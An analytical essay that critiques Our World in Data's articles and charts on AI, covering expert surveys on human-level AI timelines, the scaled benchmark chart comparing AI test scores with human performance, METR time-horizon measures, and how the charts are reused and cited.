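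When Roser wrote his article, the full-automation result for 2022 was not yet available. Grace and colleagues have since reported it as 2164, compared with 2060 for HLMI. In the survey Roser relies on most, the second takeaway therefore holds for the question about tasks but fails by 91 years for the one about occupations. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had already warned that the early HLMI result "biasedly" left out the automation question.

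Roser is honest about these problems, but he puts most of the numbers where few people will see them. In the main text he warns that experts in a technology may be poor at predicting it, and gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that human flight was 50 years away, two years before he flew. He also mentions large framing effects and definitions that differ "very much". The 77-year and 14-year gaps appear only in the appendix, and the response rate only in an endnote. Someone who reads just the main text learns that wording matters, but not that it can move the date from the middle of this century to the middle of the next, which should have been stated next to the chart.

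### Criticism of the surveys, and the replies

AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers in 2022. Of these, 738 (17%) responded and 356 (about 8%) gave complete answers to the HLMI question. The drop from 738 to 356 was partly deliberate, because each person received a random selection of questions. The low response rate is more worrying, since people with strong views about AI may be more likely to respond.

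Grace and colleagues reply that such rates are normal for a large expert survey. They paid participants and revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and they found no sign of a large bias. In the 2016 survey, the researchers compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, although the non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and the respondents 2,741. That gap probably did not matter much, because citations did not predict forecasts. The comparison can't rule out differences in opinion unrelated to citations, seniority, gender or region.

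Forecasts differed greatly by region. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Forecasts can also depend on which conference is surveyed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two more general conferences.

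A second criticism is that AI researchers may be bad at forecasting. Grace and colleagues partly agree, noting that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate but that framing effects count against this defence. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but it does not correct for a question whose framing pushes everyone's answers the same way.

AI Impacts also warns that much of the Zhang data is not directly comparable with its own, because Zhang and colleagues changed the definitions and many of the questions. Roser treats the variety as an advantage because he finds similar results from different questions more convincing. The three surveys can serve as a rough check on each other, but the differences between their results (2068, 2060 and 2061) are not good evidence of a trend.

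### How the forecasts have changed

The 2023 survey went to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still far beyond Roser's 50 years. The journal version of the paper came out in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023.

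A newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026, appears to give a later date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 2047. The survey's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, but it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost.

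The 2050 date also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or about 60% overall, so the date for an overall chance of 50% would fall between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different experts. Because the 2050 date depends on this assumption, it is not directly comparable with Roser's 2061.

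The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that this kind of AI exists, so the answers include a guess about other people's judgement. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a writer called titotal analysed an error connected with this type of question in an earlier report, and the institute revised its text.

The Metaculus forecast has moved further. In autumn 2026 its median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036), about a decade earlier than the date in Roser's article. The number of forecasters had also grown from 315 to about 1,900. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change just because different people have joined, and tracks individuals instead. They mostly moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, to later ones in 2025, and to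 earlier ones again in the first months of 2026.

Cotra's estimates have also moved earlier. A podcast summary from February 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, reports that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. In January she predicted that by the end of 2026 AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this seemed much too cautious, because the best model had already reached about 12 hours.

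*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reviews Cotra's original study. Alexander finds its premises "impressively correct" but its conclusion "twenty years too late". This verdict relies on newer forecasts of around 2030, which could also be wrong.

An archived copy of Roser's article from November 25, 2025 includes almost none of this. It still describes the 2022 survey as the "most recent study" by Grace and her colleagues and gives 2040 as the Metaculus date. Its appendix still describes the 2022 results on wording as unpublished, a month after the journal version of the paper appeared. Roser had said in an endnote that he would aim to include higher thresholds in future updates, such as the year when experts give an 80% chance, but the copy has no such figures.

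He did date the Metaculus forecast to November 2022, which helps careful readers. But the phrase "less than 20 years from now" gets less accurate every year, and readers may also find the text elsewhere, since the World Economic Forum republished it. The general conclusion that human-level AI is plausible within decades has held up better than the numbers. Most of the newer forecasts support it, and several put human-level AI within a decade.

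### A better model from November 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) handles survey wording much better. It compares five US surveys about AI and shows in the main text how the questions affect the results. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. The positive share depends heavily on the question, but it is smaller than the negative share in every survey.

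Asking experts about occupations instead of tasks changes their AI timelines by decades, so Roser could not have written "no matter how you ask" about them. He could still have used the same layout, with the two results side by side.

He also included only surveys based on probability samples, in which researchers select people at random, and left out polls that anyone can sign up for. He explains in an endnote that in one such sign-up poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a random sample, the figure fell to 3%.

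Under this rule Metaculus would not have qualified for the timelines article, since its forecasters choose to take part. The comparison is a little unfair, because Metaculus is meant to be accurate rather than representative. The expert surveys would have done better. AI Impacts randomly divided the authors from two conferences between its own survey and another, then wrote to those whose addresses it could find. The survey's weakness is that 83% of the people contacted didn't respond.

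The newer article has one lapse, in its use of a Quinnipiac poll. The poll asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser concludes that 73% "believe there is a risk", which is close but not the same. He also relies on one question from one poll, so readers can't tell how much a different wording would have changed the figure.

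## How the pages are reused, and the case of the human-performance chart

Small slips in wording matter more once other people copy the work. Our World in Data's licence lets anyone reuse its charts and articles if they give credit, and readers can now copy a chart straight to the clipboard. A chart copied this way loses the notes that explain it.

### How many people see the AI pages

The available usage figures cover the whole site. According to Oxford Martin School's *Understanding our world, one dataset at a time* (2025), Our World in Data reaches around 100 million users a year, has had over 750 million page views in five years, and is cited tens of thousands of times a year in academic research, the media and government reports. Our World in Data's *Top of the Charts* (2025) gives a lower figure of "tens of millions" of readers a year. The difference may arise because web statistics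 often count someone with a phone and a laptop as two users.

The team also reports that its charts get hundreds of millions of views a year on other websites, such as Wikipedia. The site's own pages average about 150 million views a year, so the charts are probably viewed more often elsewhere than on the original pages. However, a Wikipedia view may only mean that someone opened an article containing the chart.

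Neither organisation gives a separate count of readers or citations for the AI pages. The closest thing is the team's top-five lists for 2025, none of which includes anything about AI. The most-viewed topic pages were on greenhouse gas emissions, population growth, life expectancy, plastic pollution and poverty. The list of most-read articles covers only those published in 2025, and "Scaling up" didn't make it despite being online for more than ten months of that year. It would be a mistake to quote the 100 million users as the audience for an AI chart.

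Citations are even harder to count. Our World in Data says open licensing makes it "difficult to keep track of our citations", so it lists only those its staff hear about. Its article *How a data journalist at The Economist* (2025) says that journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *The Economist* rely on its work, but this again refers to the whole site. Individual examples show how people reuse the AI pages, but not how often.

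Some publishers republish whole articles. The World Economic Forum ran Roser's timelines article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, and the technology sites Singularity Hub and Freethink have also run articles from the AI pages. Our World in Data allows this for free, as long as publishers make clear that it is not an active contributor to their publication and don't systematically republish a large share of its content. The Forum's page has Roser's name at the top but the Forum's own licence at the bottom, which forbids commercial use and adaptation, so anyone who wants to adapt the article is better off starting from the original.

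Other people copy single charts. A popular one is Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which has a line for each of 12 abilities. In June 2024 a volunteer uploaded it to Wikimedia Commons (2024), the image library behind Wikipedia, with a link to the original and a short explanation of the scale. A course page called *AI vs. Human* includes what appears to be the same chart, described as running "to the current day". The data stop in 2023, and the text beside the chart doesn't name a source where students could check this.

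I found only weak evidence of use in AI safety.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists the chart as a useful source for "empirical claims about capability growth", but the entry reads like a machine-written summary.

### How the scale works

Tests differ in how they are scored, so putting them on one chart requires a common scale. The data come from Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors on the blog of a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They set the human score on each test at 0 and the starting AI score at –1. The Our World in Data version uses –100 instead:

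chart value = 100 × (AI score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Kiela and his co-authors set the starting score to the best AI result in the paper that introduced the test. Our World in Data calls this the "initial performance", but it isn't always the first AI score. If a test's creators tried five systems that scored between 20 and 40, the line starts from 40.

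| Starting score | Human score | AI score | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 85 | −5 ÷ 50 × 100 = –10 |
| 80 | 90 | 85 | −5 ÷ 10 × 100 = –50 |
| 40 | 90 | 100 | 10 ÷ 50 × 100 = +20 |
| 80 | 90 | 100 | 10 ÷ 10 × 100 = +100 |
| 40 | 80 | 85 | 5 ÷ 40 × 100 = +12.5 |

An AI system that scores 85 when people score 90 is five points behind, whatever earlier systems scored. On the chart, it appears almost level with people if the starting score was 40, but only halfway to human level if the starting score was 80. A perfect score can also appear slightly or far above human level, depending on the starting score. Readers can see when a line crosses zero, but they can't meaningfully compare two lines' steepness or distance from zero.

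### From a digit test to "handwriting recognition"

Few readers would recognise the names of the tests, so the Our World in Data team replaced each one with the name of an ability:

| Test | What AI systems have to do | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a given passage | Reading comprehension |
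| GSM8K | Solve school-level maths word problems | Math problem-solving |
| HellaSwag | Predict how a described scene continues | Predictive reasoning |
| SuperGLUE | Complete a set of difficult language tasks | Nuanced language interpretation |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects | General knowledge tests |

Recognising ten digits is a much narrower task than reading a doctor's letter. "Reading handwritten digits" would have been a more accurate label and just as easy to understand. The label for MMLU is better because it still describes a test.

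On the data page, the team gives its reasons for each label and classes the work as "minor processing". That fairly describes the effort, but the new labels changed the chart's meaning more than converting units would have.

### Objections to the chart

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised this kind of naming in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), whose title quotes a headline in *Nature*. She was writing about a similar graph that the journal had taken from Stanford's AI Index, not the one from Our World in Data. The *Nature* headline also made a stronger claim than Our World in Data's title, which refers only to test scores. But both graphs label their lines with the names of abilities, so most of her argument applies to both.

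Mitchell argues that an AI system can beat people on a test without having the ability the test is named after. It may have found a shortcut. One system that seemed to recognise skin cancer was relying partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, which was more common in pictures of malignant tumours. Test scores may also predict real-world performance less well for AI than for people.

Her other concern is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or very similar ones. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check for it. Contamination mainly affects the chart's newer lines, such as MMLU and GSM8K, because the models behind them were trained on huge collections of text. It is much less of a concern for the early digit-recognition systems.

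The people who supplied the data had made similar criticisms. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the first version of the figure in *Dynabench* to show how quickly tests were becoming obsolete. They wanted researchers to replace fixed tests with ones that people keep updating to catch the latest models' mistakes. A line that reaches zero in their figure marks a test that is no longer useful, but on Our World in Data it looks like an ability that AI has mastered.

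As evidence for their view, Kiela and colleagues pointed to models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% on questions that people had written to fool such models. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the new questions targeted the models' weaknesses, and it describes systems from 2021. It still shows that a model with a very high score could have large gaps in its abilities.

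The human scores are doubtful too. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that researchers often use small groups of people who were easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, and leave out the margin of error. The zero line can therefore represent students on one test and specialists on another. In the first table, lowering the human score from 90 to 80 is enough to move the same AI system from –10, below human level, to +12.5, above it.

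### What can be said for the chart

The chart does support a more limited claim, that AI systems now reach the human scores on new tests much faster than they used to. Some older tests took decades. When researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tasks, they described solving it as beyond the methods of the time, yet models reached the human score within a year. Its replacement, SuperGLUE, was meant to last longer, but models reached the human score even faster. Doubts about what the tests measure don't change those dates, although models may have reached some of the later scores sooner because test questions were in their training data.

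The chart's general impression of rapid AI progress across many kinds of task has also held up well since 2023, although the label "complex reasoning" overstated what one of the tests measured.

The chart's age is now a bigger problem. In 2023 Contextual AI called the two-year-old original "hopelessly outdated", and the replacement data are now three years old. Adding new scores from the same tests wouldn't help much. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes how the best systems end up with almost identical scores on widely used tests, including HumanEval, the chart's test of code generation. Our World in Data plans an update for December 17, 2026, which will need harder tests to be useful.

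### Later ways of showing capability

Some newer charts keep the name of the test. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) names MMLU in its title and briefly explains the test underneath. The test's age is still a problem, because leading models were already scoring around 90% on it by late 2024. A country can therefore appear to have caught up simply because the leaders have little room left to improve.

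A chart based on work by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people instead of by test scores. METR's researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of the AI's success rate against the time people took. In May 2025, Our World in Data (2025) reported that the best systems could complete tasks that take people 20 minutes with 80% success. Before 2023, the figure was about ten seconds.

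An AI system's "time horizon" depends on the success rate chosen, so that rate is an essential part of the result. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes is 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If h is 80 minutes, the AI succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks, 50% of 80-minute tasks and 20% of 320-minute tasks. Its time horizon is therefore 80 minutes at a 50% success rate but 20 minutes at 80%.

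This makes it easy to exaggerate progress. Cotra noted that by March 2026 the best model had reached about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. If the simple curve is right, that corresponds to three hours at 80%, a ninefold increase from 20 minutes at 80% in May 2025. Comparing the 12 hours directly with the 20 minutes makes the increase over those ten months look 36-fold.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Time is easier to interpret than a distance from zero, and the scale has no fixed maximum. But the tasks are mostly about software, and Our World in Data warns that it is unclear how far the results generalise. Romero and colleagues consider the approach an improvement but note that the people whose times METR uses are an unusual group.

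Other researchers have tried to describe human ability in more detail. Romero and colleagues rate questions by how many people in the world could answer them. If each level up means that a tenth as many people can answer, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. They have to estimate many of these shares with a language model, which is a weakness. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead describes each level of nine abilities in words. Its scales are easy for policymakers to read, but the published ratings date from November 2024.

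### How "90%" changed its meaning

A summary can distort a result even when the original text is on the same page. In the timelines article, Roser described a survey that asked 356 experts when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and reported that "90% gave a date within the next 100 years". The World Economic Forum's copy of the article opens with a summary saying that "90% believe it's plausible that the AI transformation" could happen within the next 100 years.

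The summary repeats the 90% figure but changes what it measures. Nobody asked the experts what they found plausible. An expert who saw a 30% chance within 100 years might well call that plausible, but would not be among the 90%. The survey was also about what machines could do, not about a transformation of the world. The summary seems to combine Roser's statistic with his closing paragraph, where he writes that people who study AI "find it plausible" that a huge change is coming.

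Readers of the summary can't tell what the experts said. The summary isn't alarmist, and in one way it is weaker than the original, since "plausible" could mean much less than 50%. An accurate version would have been shorter: "In a 2022 survey, 90% of 356 AI experts gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance within 100 years."

### Checking and citing a copied chart

A reader can start with the data page and then check which years the data cover. The page usually comes up in a search for the chart's title, and the copy on Wikimedia Commons links to it directly. The human-performance chart covers 1998–2023, and the team last updated the data on April 2, 2024. The chart's metadata file, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), also lists an update date of August 17, 2026, but the data still end in 2023.

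The next step is to open the original source. The data page names the 2021 *Dynabench* paper, which can't contain results from 2023. The full citation leads to the Contextual AI blog post, which explains the formula and the choice of starting score.

Finally, it is better to cite an archived copy. The one suggested on the data page dates from November 2, 2026. Archived pages, such as one that Our World in Data (2026) saved on February 3, show the date and time at the top and link to the previous and live versions, so readers can check whether anything has changed. A good caption for this chart would give its title, the years covered, "Kiela et al. (2023) – with minor processing by Our World in Data", and the archive date.

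Republishing the chart's data requires more care than republishing its image. The volunteer who uploaded the chart to Wikimedia Commons labelled it CC BY, but the metadata file lists the underlying data as copyright of Contextual AI and not for redistribution.

Globaia (2026) captions its copy of METR's chart well. The caption names METR as the source and gives the test version and the date of the data, April 7, 2026. It also explains that the time horizon is for a 50% success rate, the shaded bands are 95% confidence intervals, and the dashed line shows a doubling every 129 days since 2023.
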